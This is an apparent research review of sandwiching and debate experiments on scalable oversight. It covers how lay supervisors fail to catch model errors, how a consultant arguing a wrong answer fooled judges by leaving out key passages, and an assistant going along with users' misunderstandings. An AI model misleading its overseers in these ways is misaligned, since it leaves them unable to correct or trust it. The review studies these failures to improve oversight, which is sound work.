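# Sandwiching experiments on instruction intent: non-expert supervisors and expert-held answers

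## What sandwiching is, and what it means to sandwich on intent

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people who cannot do a task well can get an AI model to do it well. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than most people but less capable than specialists, and the name comes from the model's position between the two groups. Lay people supervise the model without help from the specialists, who judge the result at the end.

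Sandwiching comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for supervision methods that still work once AI systems outperform their supervisors. Most sandwiching experiments have used questions with a known right answer. But a specialist's instruction may mean one thing to colleagues and another to everyone else. Sandwiching on intent tests whether lay people can get a model to do what the specialist meant when that meaning is hidden from them.

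### The proposal, the roles and the loops

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021, though *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell with anticipating the idea in 2019. Cotra started with the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had been trained on a lot of text about illness and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on a web forum, but by default it imitated them. Cotra saw this gap between what a model could do and what its users could get from it as a small version of the problem of supervising systems more capable than any person. Studying the gap is difficult because somebody has to know when it has closed, but experts can tell as long as they still know more than the model.

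In each of Cotra's examples, researchers train a model with help from experts, then look for a process that would let non-experts match its performance. For coding, the experts are software engineers, who provide demonstrations and feedback, and the non-experts are people who cannot code. For long answers in economics or physics, they are specialists and people who know very little about the subject. For translation between English and French, they are fluent speakers of both languages and people who speak only one and have at most a dictionary for the other. The score that a model reaches under expert supervision is the expert ceiling, and the aim is to see how close to it non-experts can come. Cotra guessed that they would need some mix of aids: models trained to explain technical terms or summarise papers, ways of splitting a problem among many people, simpler explanations from the model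 of what it is doing, and better methods for telling the workers' good judgements from their mistakes.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles. The supervisors are lay participants who understand the task and want it done properly, but lack some knowledge or skill they need to do it reliably or to check the model's work. The model has most of the necessary skill but does not reliably apply it. Under Bowman and colleagues' working definition, a model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some further training or a few worked examples, makes it perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable but still performs poorly when simply asked. The experts have everything they need to judge the work and make a good-faith effort to do so.

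The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the supervisors try to align the model, check the results, and try again until they are satisfied. The experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the supervision method based on the experts' verdict and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any method of the type under study is good enough and, if none is, how often and how badly such methods fail. The eventual aim is a method that supervisors can use correctly on the first attempt, without experts to catch mistakes afterwards.

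Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol in two ways for their first experiment, in which lay people using a chat assistant did better on hard multiple-choice questions than either did alone. First, they kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not retrain it. They argue that this loses little, because success through conversation alone is nearly as good evidence as success in the full protocol, and the resulting answers could later serve as training data. Second, they used the answer keys of existing datasets in place of experts. This loses more, because without experts there is no direct measure of the best performance the same model could have reached under good supervision, and the tasks must be ones that have an answer key. They list their use of unambiguous questions as a limitation. In a study of ambiguous instructions, fixing the model does no harm, but replacing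 the experts is a problem because someone has to decide what an instruction meant before there can be an answer key.

### Keeping the experts out

In the discussion under Cotra's proposal, the alignment researcher John Wentworth predicted that many readers would miss the requirement that makes the problem interesting, which is that training must involve neither the experts nor any data from them. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized it more. Her own case for sandwiching depends on this requirement. She hoped that a method that let lay people match experts in several domains would keep working after models had overtaken the experts. That hope is reasonable only if no expertise went into the tools the lay people used. Otherwise, the method may fail once models overtake the experts, because no one will have the expertise it needs.

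The rule also applies to the researchers, since Cotra wanted a procedure that did not rely on their own understanding of the particular field. Bowman and colleagues extended the rule to anything the experts had already written. In their medical example, people without clinical training try to get sound advice from a model without talking to a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The model has trained on that literature, but this doesn't break the rule, because the supervisors are trying to draw out what the model learned from specialists' writing.

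A leak is any route by which information about the experts' answers reaches the supervisors, the model or the people tuning the method. Some leaks are deliberate. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked, and acknowledged that this removed one of the main difficulties the protocol is meant to create. The outer loop leaks more slowly, because each revision in response to expert scores brings a little of the experts' knowledge into the method.

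### Correctness and intent

The right response to an instruction can depend on who gives it, whereas the melting point of lead is the same whoever asks. Suppose a model receives the instruction "List the patient's negative findings." Most people take "negative" to mean bad and would expect a list of the worrying results. This is the lay reading, the one a person without specialist knowledge would give. A doctor means something close to the opposite: the signs and abnormalities that the examiner looked for and did not find. A list of worrying results would fail the doctor even if every entry were accurate, but it might be just what the patient's daughter wanted if she had typed the same words.

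An instruction has a right answer only relative to someone's purpose, so an experimenter who wants to score the response has to decide whose purpose counts. The intended answer is a written record of what the instruction was meant to ask for. The experts hold it, and it is used only for scoring. An instruction is a divergent item if its intended answer differs from the lay reading. Only divergent items test the supervisors, because a layperson's guess is already correct on all the others.

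The difference matters for the inner loop, which ends when the supervisors are satisfied. A lay person facing a hard physics question usually knows that it is hard, but may see no difficulty in a phrase like "negative findings". The model then produces the worrying results, which look like what was requested, and the supervisor stops, confident but wrong. Bowman and colleagues' participants could cross-examine the assistant because they knew they didn't know the answer. On a divergent item, the supervisor first has to suspect that there is something to find out, and a supervision method that works well on exam questions may not help with that.

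### Whose purpose it is

Purpose can sit in three different places in such an experiment, and the experiment tests something different in each case.

The supervisor may be the one who holds the intent. A lay person wants something, the model makes it, and an expert checks whether it meets the person's wishes. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this with website design in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. The user starts with a short request, such as wanting to build a recipe-sharing platform, but has a much fuller set of requirements in mind. The model asks a series of multiple-choice and ranking questions, to which the user may also reply "don't know" or "don't care", and then writes a professional requirements document. The score is the fraction of the user's real requirements that the document satisfies. This design tests whether questioning can draw out a purpose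 that someone cannot state in full, and whether the model then serves that purpose in ways the person could not have specified or checked. It does not test whether a lay person can work out what a specialist meant, because the purpose is the supervisor's own.

Alternatively, the expert writes the instruction and the supervisor sees only its wording. The doctor writes "List the patient's negative findings" and records what she wants. The lay supervisor has the instruction, the patient's notes and the model. The medical usage may well appear in the model's training text, so the model can probably supply the knowledge needed to interpret the phrase. The supervisor has to draw out that knowledge and decide whether to believe it, perhaps by asking the model how different readers would take the phrase, or by getting it to produce both lists and explain the difference. This tests whether supervision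 can recover a specialist's meaning from words that mislead the supervisor. It also gives the experimenter a secure answer to score against, since the doctor has an authority over the meaning of her instruction that nobody has over a fact of physics. To be fair, an item must turn only on specialist knowledge that the model could supply. If the doctor privately wanted only the findings about the heart, and nothing in the wording or the notes pointed that way, neither a layperson nor another doctor could discover it, and scores on the item would reflect luck.

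In the remaining arrangement, the purpose is a third party's, and the supervisor and the expert both have to interpret the text. For example, when an insurer asks for negative findings on a form, a clerk and a doctor each have to decide what the insurer wants. Lawyers reading statutes and engineers reading a client's brief are in the same position, as is much professional work. The expert is a better-informed interpreter but no longer the authority. An experiment of this sort can show whether lay supervision arrives at the expert's reading, but the experimenter can find out whether it arrives at the purpose only by asking the third party. If there is no one to ask, two experts may read the text differently, and their disagreement becomes a measurement problem.

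A study of specialist instructions needs instructions written by the expert. In fields where real instructions come from a third party, it can use a third party's text, but this gives a less definite standard for judging answers. A study in which the supervisor already knows the instruction's purpose answers a related but different question.

### The business owner and the lawyer

Wentworth doubted that experiments alone would get very far. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that nobody could find a solution to the sandwiching problem that carries over between domains without major conceptual progress on outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a goal or training signal that captures what people want. His evidence came from ordinary business. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but knows no law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what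 the owner wants. The owner stands for the lay supervisor, the lawyer for the model, and an owner trained in contract law for the expert. Wentworth expected that the trained owner would usually end up with a much better contract than the other two could produce together. He had seen the same pattern first-hand with product designers who cannot code and customers choosing a mortgage. People have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but in his view they have no good solution in practice.

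Cotra granted that Wentworth might be right about the need for new concepts, but she thought that attempts at sandwiching could produce some of them as well as show that they were missing. She disagreed with him about how hard the problem is, replying that very little effort had gone into it and that nobody yet knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. Wentworth answered that the history of contracts was a large body of evidence on a very similar problem. Like Cotra, he expected empirical work to be useful, partly because it might fail in instructive ways.

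Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the thread, suggested a way around the difficulty. An owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as one who knew it from the start. A year of study is impractical, but a large team of AI copies, each working briefly on a piece of the problem, might substitute for it. Wentworth objected that this assumes the problem breaks into pieces of a manageable size, and Cotra agreed that it does.

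The contract case gives good reason to expect a gap, but weaker reason to expect it to stay wide. Nobody in the thread had measured how much worse the ordinary owner's contract is, and a method that recovered most of the difference would be useful even if the legally trained owner still did better. The prediction is also about a solution that works across domains, so success in medicine alone would not refute it. It also concerns a supervisor who knows the purpose of the work. A supervisor who lacks that too is like an office junior who has to brief the lawyer from the owner's note. The junior is plainly worse off in one respect, because he cannot look at a draft and feel that it is wrong, but his task may be easier in another. What the owner wants from a contract can be vague and half-formed, and Shah's year of study would not clarify it. Study would help with the medical meaning of "negative",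 which is a settled convention that anyone can learn in a minute once they know there is something to learn.

### When neither side is mistaken

Charlie Steiner raised a different objection in the same thread. Sandwiching treats any departure from the experts' judgement as an error, but people can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose the lay workers mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support a right to it. It would be odd to call the experiment a success if the workers trained a model to give the experts' opinion. Steiner was content with sandwiching for medical advice, where people largely agree about what makes advice good, but pessimistic about it for moral questions.

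Cotra disagreed that morality was the dividing line. She thought the line depended on whether the people evaluating the model had trouble telling what was going on, which can happen in any subject. Wentworth replied that the values that decide whether an AI system is safe are mostly ones so obvious that nobody states them, rather than ones people argue about. One example is the wish that a design for a fusion power plant should not double as a design for a bomb. He did not assume there was any fact about which decisions are good, and he said that working out what a single person wants was hard enough.

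An experimenter on intent can use this last remark. If the hidden quantity is what a named author meant by a particular sentence, a low score is fair to a supervisor who would have wanted something else, because the task was to find the author's meaning. Steiner's objection still applies where the text belongs to a third party and the expert's reading rests partly on preference. It also applies when the experts' record contains an opinion about what the author ought to have wanted. For example, if a doctor writes down "the negative findings, in order of importance", the words "in order of importance" may record taste rather than meaning.

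### Weaker models in the supervisor's place

In a separate post, Bowman estimated that a single item takes a human participant at least tens of minutes and that a study with people usually takes weeks to set up. As a faster alternative, he suggested artificial sandwiching, in which a deliberately weakened language model plays the lay person and a trial takes hours. For instance, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read all of a long text. More recently, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge gives more accurate reward labels to a stronger model's answers after hearing two advocates argue than after hearing one or none.

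Bowman acknowledged the drawbacks. Researchers get no practice working with people, and they do not see the particular misunderstandings that arise between people and models. Another problem is that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one can win trivially by handing the task to the stronger one and accepting whatever comes back. The experimenter then has to introduce a conflict artificially, as debate does by assigning one side the wrong answer.

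A commenter under the post described the loss differently. They saw the interesting part of sandwiching as getting information about the goal from the human to the AI, which is a problem even when the AI is more competent than the human. Debate avoids this problem because the judge only has to choose between the answers presented. The commenter suggested giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and testing whether the large model could be made to carry it out. Bowman replied that he mainly wanted a quick way to pilot techniques before adapting them for people.

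The website study by Zhou and colleagues comes close to the commenter's suggestion. Language models wrote the hidden requirements based on real websites, another model played the user who held them, and a separate model did most of the scoring. One hired lay person worked through ten cases. The results therefore depend heavily on whether a model playing a user behaves like a real user.

On current evidence, language models simulate users poorly, and in ways that make the system under test look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, took a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer and had 451 people play the part instead, across the same 165 tasks. They then scored 31 simulators on how closely they matched the people, using an index from 0 to 100 that averages measures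 of conversational behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the service. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people. The simulators were models of GPT-5.1's generation and earlier, so newer ones may do better, but among those tested, more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully.

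Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from the same benchmark. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulation understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so a researcher could not correct the error by subtracting a constant. Researchers also cannot rely on existing tests to catch a bad simulator. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four test suites all failed to detect a simulator that gave a chosen agent more favourable feedback, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

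These failures affect exactly what an intent experiment measures. If a simulated user gives the whole purpose in the first message, there is nothing left to elicit, and if it never pushes back, the experiment cannot show whether a lay person would have noticed a misreading. When the purpose belongs to the expert, the supervisor must also be someone who takes "negative findings" to mean bad news. A small language model was very likely trained on enough medical text to interpret the phrase correctly, and instructing it to act ignorant does not remove that knowledge. Weaker models can help researchers find faults in an interface or a set of instructions before anyone pays participants, but researchers still need lay people to provide the lay reading.

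## What non-experts achieved with a chat assistant on hard questions

In the first sandwiching experiment, lay people using a chat assistant scored much higher than either they or the assistant did alone. A later study with questions further from everyday knowledge did not replicate this result. A reanalysis of the original transcripts also suggests that part of the gain may have come simply from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest.

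### The first test

Bowman and colleagues used a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to be helpful in conversation. Participants worked on one of two tasks. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, from high-school level to professional tests in fields such as law, and many require knowledge that most people lack. QuALITY asks about texts of around 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any fluent reader can answer these questions given time, so the researchers made participants non-experts by limiting them to five minutes. Participants had to rely on the assistant, which had the full text.

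The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, choosing among four options and stating their confidence. On MMLU the chat window started empty, so participants decided what to tell the assistant. They could also clear the conversation and start again.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence in the answers and how often they were right, so lower is better.

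| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Model asked directly | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model given five example answers | 61.9 | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
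| People with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

One person with the assistant beat the best automatic use of the model by about ten points on both tasks. Pooling four people's answers, with more weight on the confident ones, added under three points on MMLU and nine on QuALITY. The expert figures are less reliable than the others. For MMLU, the dataset's creators supposed that a committee of specialists would score about 90, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who read without a time limit. No expert supervised this model, so neither figure measures how well experts could do with it.

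On QuALITY, where people had been underconfident, access to the assistant raised average confidence from 38 to 75 per cent and improved calibration. On MMLU, it raised average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent, more than accuracy justified, and doubled calibration error. When the pooled MMLU answer had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. Such overconfidence is a problem for a procedure in which supervisors stop when they feel satisfied.

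### How participants questioned the assistant

The transcripts and participants' notes show that people did much more than copy the assistant's answers. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and specific facts before asking for an answer, which one of them thought had kept false answers from taking hold. They also asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions, and looked for inconsistencies.

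One question concerned a deed that restricted a piece of land to houses on lots of at least two acres. The participant asked the assistant what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and then asked which of them a limit on lot size would be. The assistant correctly picked the negative covenant, which is a promise not to do something. On QuALITY, participants mostly asked for quotations and then searched for them in the text, so they could check the assistant against it.

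Cross-examination did not always work, because starting a new conversation can reveal inconsistent answers but not an error the assistant makes consistently. Another participant had to identify which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. Over three separate conversations, the assistant praised the democratic groups, named democratic leadership as the most productive, and rejected authoritarian leadership. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

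The design also departed from full sandwiching in ways that affect how the gain should be interpreted. The researchers excluded the strongest participant on each task, whose unaided scores were 84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY, because these people could hardly count as non-experts. They were also the people the assistant was least likely to help.

The other participants improved by only 0.7 per cent on average between the first and second halves of their assisted work, so seeing the correct answer after each question seems to have taught them little after the early questions. But a few early answers may be enough to teach people how far to trust an assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about physics, probability and logic with an assistant instructed to argue for the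 right or the wrong answer. Each participant had just five conversations. When shown the correct answer after each one, people came to follow a consistently accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent. Bowman and colleagues' participants may therefore have judged their assistant partly from correct answers that a real supervisor would not have.

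### Supervisors who start from almost nothing

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports two experiments whose questions were meant to be ones lay people would know very little about. The first had 192 participants in the United Kingdom. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The legal and medical questions came from published question books, and a parsing program determined which Lojban sentences were grammatical. The researchers chose the questions so that the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly when asked directly. Participants knew that the assistant was right most of the time but not always, and their instructions included the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

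Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the assistant, and then gave a probability again, taking about seven minutes per question. Their average accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71, but the assistant's direct answers alone scored 0.75.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the assistant's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right. The overall score of 0.71 implies that participants also went wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the assistant had answered correctly, so they lost more by doubting correct answers than they gained on the wrong ones. The researchers read the 72 successful conversations. In 40 of them, participants had drawn contradictions out of the assistant or pieced the answer together from its replies, as a supervisor is supposed to do. This checking caught only about one in five of the assistant's errors. In another 20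 conversations, the assistant had argued for the right answer this time. The remaining 12 included slips of the hand and a participant who broke the rules by looking the answer up.

Half the participants began by reading two arguments from the model, one for each answer. This made them less willing to follow the assistant afterwards, but it did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, which was 0.73 against 0.69 for the others. In an exploratory analysis, they did better on the questions the assistant got wrong. Their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, but when the assistant is right three times in four, people who trust it on every question will look well calibrated.

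Offering a bonus made no detectable difference. Half the participants knew they could earn £6 if GPT-3.5's accuracy on new questions rose by ten percentage points when it imitated their questioning. Nobody earned the bonus, though accuracy rose from 75 to 84.9 per cent when GPT-3.5 imitated one participant whose conversations were unusually long.

### Beating both sides without checking anything

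Participants outperformed the model they worked with in Bowman and colleagues' study, but not in Recchia and colleagues' study. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly explained by a simple rule of answering when you know the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, a lay person knows 40 of the answers, knows which 40 they are, and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 right by luck for an unaided score of 55. The model answers 60 questions correctly, spread evenly, so it gets 24 of the 40 she knows and 36 of the 60 she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the rest, she scores 40 + 36 = 76, beating the model by 16 points without examining anything it wrote. All 16 points come from questions she could have answered without the model, and she accepts all 24 of its mistakes on the 60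 questions where she needed to supervise it.

Her gain over the model is the share of questions that she knows and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as models improve. If the model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, again spread evenly, the pair scores 40 + 54 = 94, a gain of 4 points. If the model answers correctly every question she knows, the gain is zero, however many mistakes it makes on the others.

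The MMLU scores fit this arithmetic closely. Someone who knew about 43 per cent of the answers to four-option questions and guessed the rest would score 57.2, which matches the unaided score. If that person instead deferred on the remaining 57 per cent to a model that is right 57.2 per cent of the time, they would score 75.6. The participants scored 75.4. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people know exactly what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they find easy and the ones they find hard. It cannot show that participants followed the rule, only that they could have reached their score without any real oversight. On QuALITY the same calculation gives 72.0, but the actual score was 76.8, which leaves more room for skills such as finding quotations.

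The transcripts also support this. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed them and found that MMLU conversations leading to a right answer contained 4.5 participant messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those leading to a wrong answer. In a second set of data from the same team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. We would expect successful conversations to be short if participants either knew the answer or deferred at once. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because hard questions tend to produce both long conversations and wrong answers.

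The rule was of little use in Recchia and colleagues' own study. Participants started barely above chance, and even when they said they were doing more than guessing, their initial answers were right only 60 per cent of the time. The model was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have been less accurate if they had preferred those answers to the model's.

Combining human and model judgments can be more accurate than using either alone, even when the people never see the model's work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had a model and lay raters separately judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The model was right 87.7 per cent of the time and a majority vote of the raters 80.6 per cent. Using the model's verdict when it was confident and the raters' verdict otherwise raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent. On the 280 sentences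 that went to the raters, they were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the model 60.5 per cent. The raters did not supervise the model, and the gain came entirely from sending each sentence to whichever was more likely to judge it correctly.

The possible gain from combining people with a model depends on how often people are right where the model is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call this share the opportunity, and found it to be 12.7 per cent across 3,957 questions on tasks related to AI safety. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found 8.9 per cent on another collection, using GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On the hard QuALITY questions in that collection, GPT-5-mini scored 80.6 per cent and individual people 51.5 per cent, so a supervisor has much less to contribute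 on that task than in 2022.

### Holding on to what one knows

Assistance can also reduce people's accuracy on questions the model gets wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three unaided raters answered 36.7 per cent of these questions correctly, while groups who saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, answered only 20.6 per cent correctly. The drop barely showed in overall accuracy, which went from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, because the assisted groups did better where the model was right. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison between conditions was observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole drop. Xu and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they showed people a model's two most likely answers. People gained 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right but made no significant gain where they were wrong.

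The rule "answer if you know" also depends on people still using their own knowledge when a fluent answer is available. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with questions about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3 per cent of the time. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying for accuracy made participants consult the AI less often, but they still declined far less than people without it. Because the questions were chosen to make the advice bad, the results don't show how much accuracy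 people would lose in ordinary use. They do show that people can stop using what they know, in which case even the modest gain from selective deference disappears.

### Research that strengthened the wrong answer

Two psychological biases could produce such results. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and give it more weight. A supervisor who believes the model is usually right is susceptible to both.

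Recchia and colleagues' second study gave supervisors plenty of time and independent sources. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions came from the same four fields, except that the Lojban ones were now about translation. This time domain experts wrote or checked the questions, and the team altered the legal and medical ones so that a web search would not turn up the originals. For each question, participants gave a probability and then read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, which was right three times in four. They updated their probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final figure. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

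The extra guidance did not improve accuracy, which was 0.73 with it and 0.74 without it. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with guidance did significantly worse. This may be partly because the guidance was poor. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only about 40 per cent of the suggestions likely to guide a non-expert usefully.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after looking for evidence, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups, and it persisted among later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have grown surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the argument. For example, a mistaken legal argument can cite a real rule, and someone who finds that rule online may feel that the whole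 argument has been confirmed.

A separate group of ten people answered the same questions using only web search, without seeing GPT-4's answer. Their accuracy averaged 0.73 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.90, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who saw the answer. Those 106 clustered much more tightly around 0.74, close to GPT-4's own accuracy. The group of ten was small and not randomly assigned, but its results are what one would expect if seeing the model's answer raises the scores of weak searchers and lowers those of strong ones.

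The information supervisors are shown seems to matter as much as the time they spend on it. Jain and colleagues compared several ways of helping raters with the sentences on which their model was unsure. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the model's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided raters where the verdict was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, however, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest display of the model's work lowered accuracy overall.

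### From answers to intent

Bowman and colleagues' participants found the assistant more helpful on factual questions than on questions of interpretation. When asked about a story's message, for instance, it was more likely to invent things or read too much into slight hints in the text. These impressions come from a handful of people using a 2022 model, and a story's message is vaguer than most professional instructions. What the doctor meant by "negative findings" is also a question of interpretation, but a supervisor who asks what the phrase means in a medical record is asking a factual question, the kind on which participants trusted the assistant most. The participant with the land deed asked such a question about a negative covenant, though readers think to ask about legal jargon and not about an everyday word.

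Some tactics that worked for participants could backfire when the task is to work out what an instruction means. QuALITY participants did well by building confirmed facts into their next question, such as asking why a character was not at the party rather than whether he was there. A supervisor who is mistakenly sure that "negative" means bad would ask which results are worrying, and would get a good answer to that question even though the instruction's writer meant something else. Bowman and colleagues also noticed that the assistant sometimes went along with participants' misunderstandings.

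Supervisors can leave out information that the model needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain them. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and a control group using whatever sources they liked did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the people had to describe a situation in their own words, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants could paste in a complete exam question. A supervisor working on intent can also paste in the instruction. This matters because someone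 who rewrites "negative findings" as "bad results" removes the words that the model could have used to work out the doctor's meaning.

Selective deference also works differently when the hidden quantity is intent. A supervisor who is sure of the lay reading, and defers only when in doubt, will override the model on divergent items, where her reading is wrong and the model's may be right. If the model reads 60 of 100 such items correctly, she could score 60 by always deferring, but close to zero by deferring only when in doubt. A good result is easier to interpret, however, because supervisors know almost none of the correct readings themselves. If they beat the model on these items, they cannot have done it by filling in what they already knew.

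## What debate studies add about judges who lack the evidence

The lay people in the chat experiments mostly had to decide for themselves when to doubt the assistant. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers, and each gives the judge reasons to doubt the other. The judge, who knows less than either advocate, then picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which would make arguing for the truth the best way to win.

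Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one advocate argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In most of these studies, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The opposing arguments that some participants read in *Confirmation bias* partly resembled a debate, but neither replied to the other.

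### Hiding a text from the judge

To test debate, researchers need judges who know less than the advocates. Most early studies created this gap by withholding a text from people who could have understood it. They used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts also used in the first sandwiching experiment, and mostly its science-fiction stories. The advocates read the story, but in the usual design the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and any passages the advocates quote. Software confirms that each quotation comes from the story.

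When the story is withheld, all judges lack the same evidence, and hardly any have outside knowledge of an obscure story. In the debates collected for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges started within five percentage points of even odds 91 per cent of the time. Researchers can also easily estimate the expert ceiling by giving the judge the story, whereas they cannot give a lay person a medical education in an afternoon.

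Lacking a document is different from lacking expertise. A judge who has not read the story knows what she is missing and understands each quoted passage when she sees it. A person with no medical training can read a patient's whole file without understanding it, and a quotation from a textbook may itself need explaining. Untrained people also bring their own beliefs, some of them wrong, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test judges with strong views. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the hidden-text gap artificial because they expect future AI systems to surpass people in reasoning and knowledge too. An intent experiment is even less like hiding a text, because the supervisor has read the whole instruction but may never have heard of the convention she needs to interpret it.

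### Results from 2022 to 2024

These studies are dated, because their advocates were people or models several generations behind today's. They are still useful for working out where the benefit of debate came from.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers. Workers did better when they also saw short passages that writers had picked out to support each answer, but adding the writers' arguments did not help further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and allowed judges five minutes. Judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time with the passages alone and 72.2 per cent with both rounds of argument added, a difference that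 was not significant.

Michael and colleagues withheld the story completely from the judge, who could question the advocates over several rounds. Their 19 participants, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns as advocates and judges. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time in debates and 74 per cent in consultancies. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, often by leaving out the passage that would have settled the question. With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges did about equally well in debates (78 per cent) and consultancies (80 per cent), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

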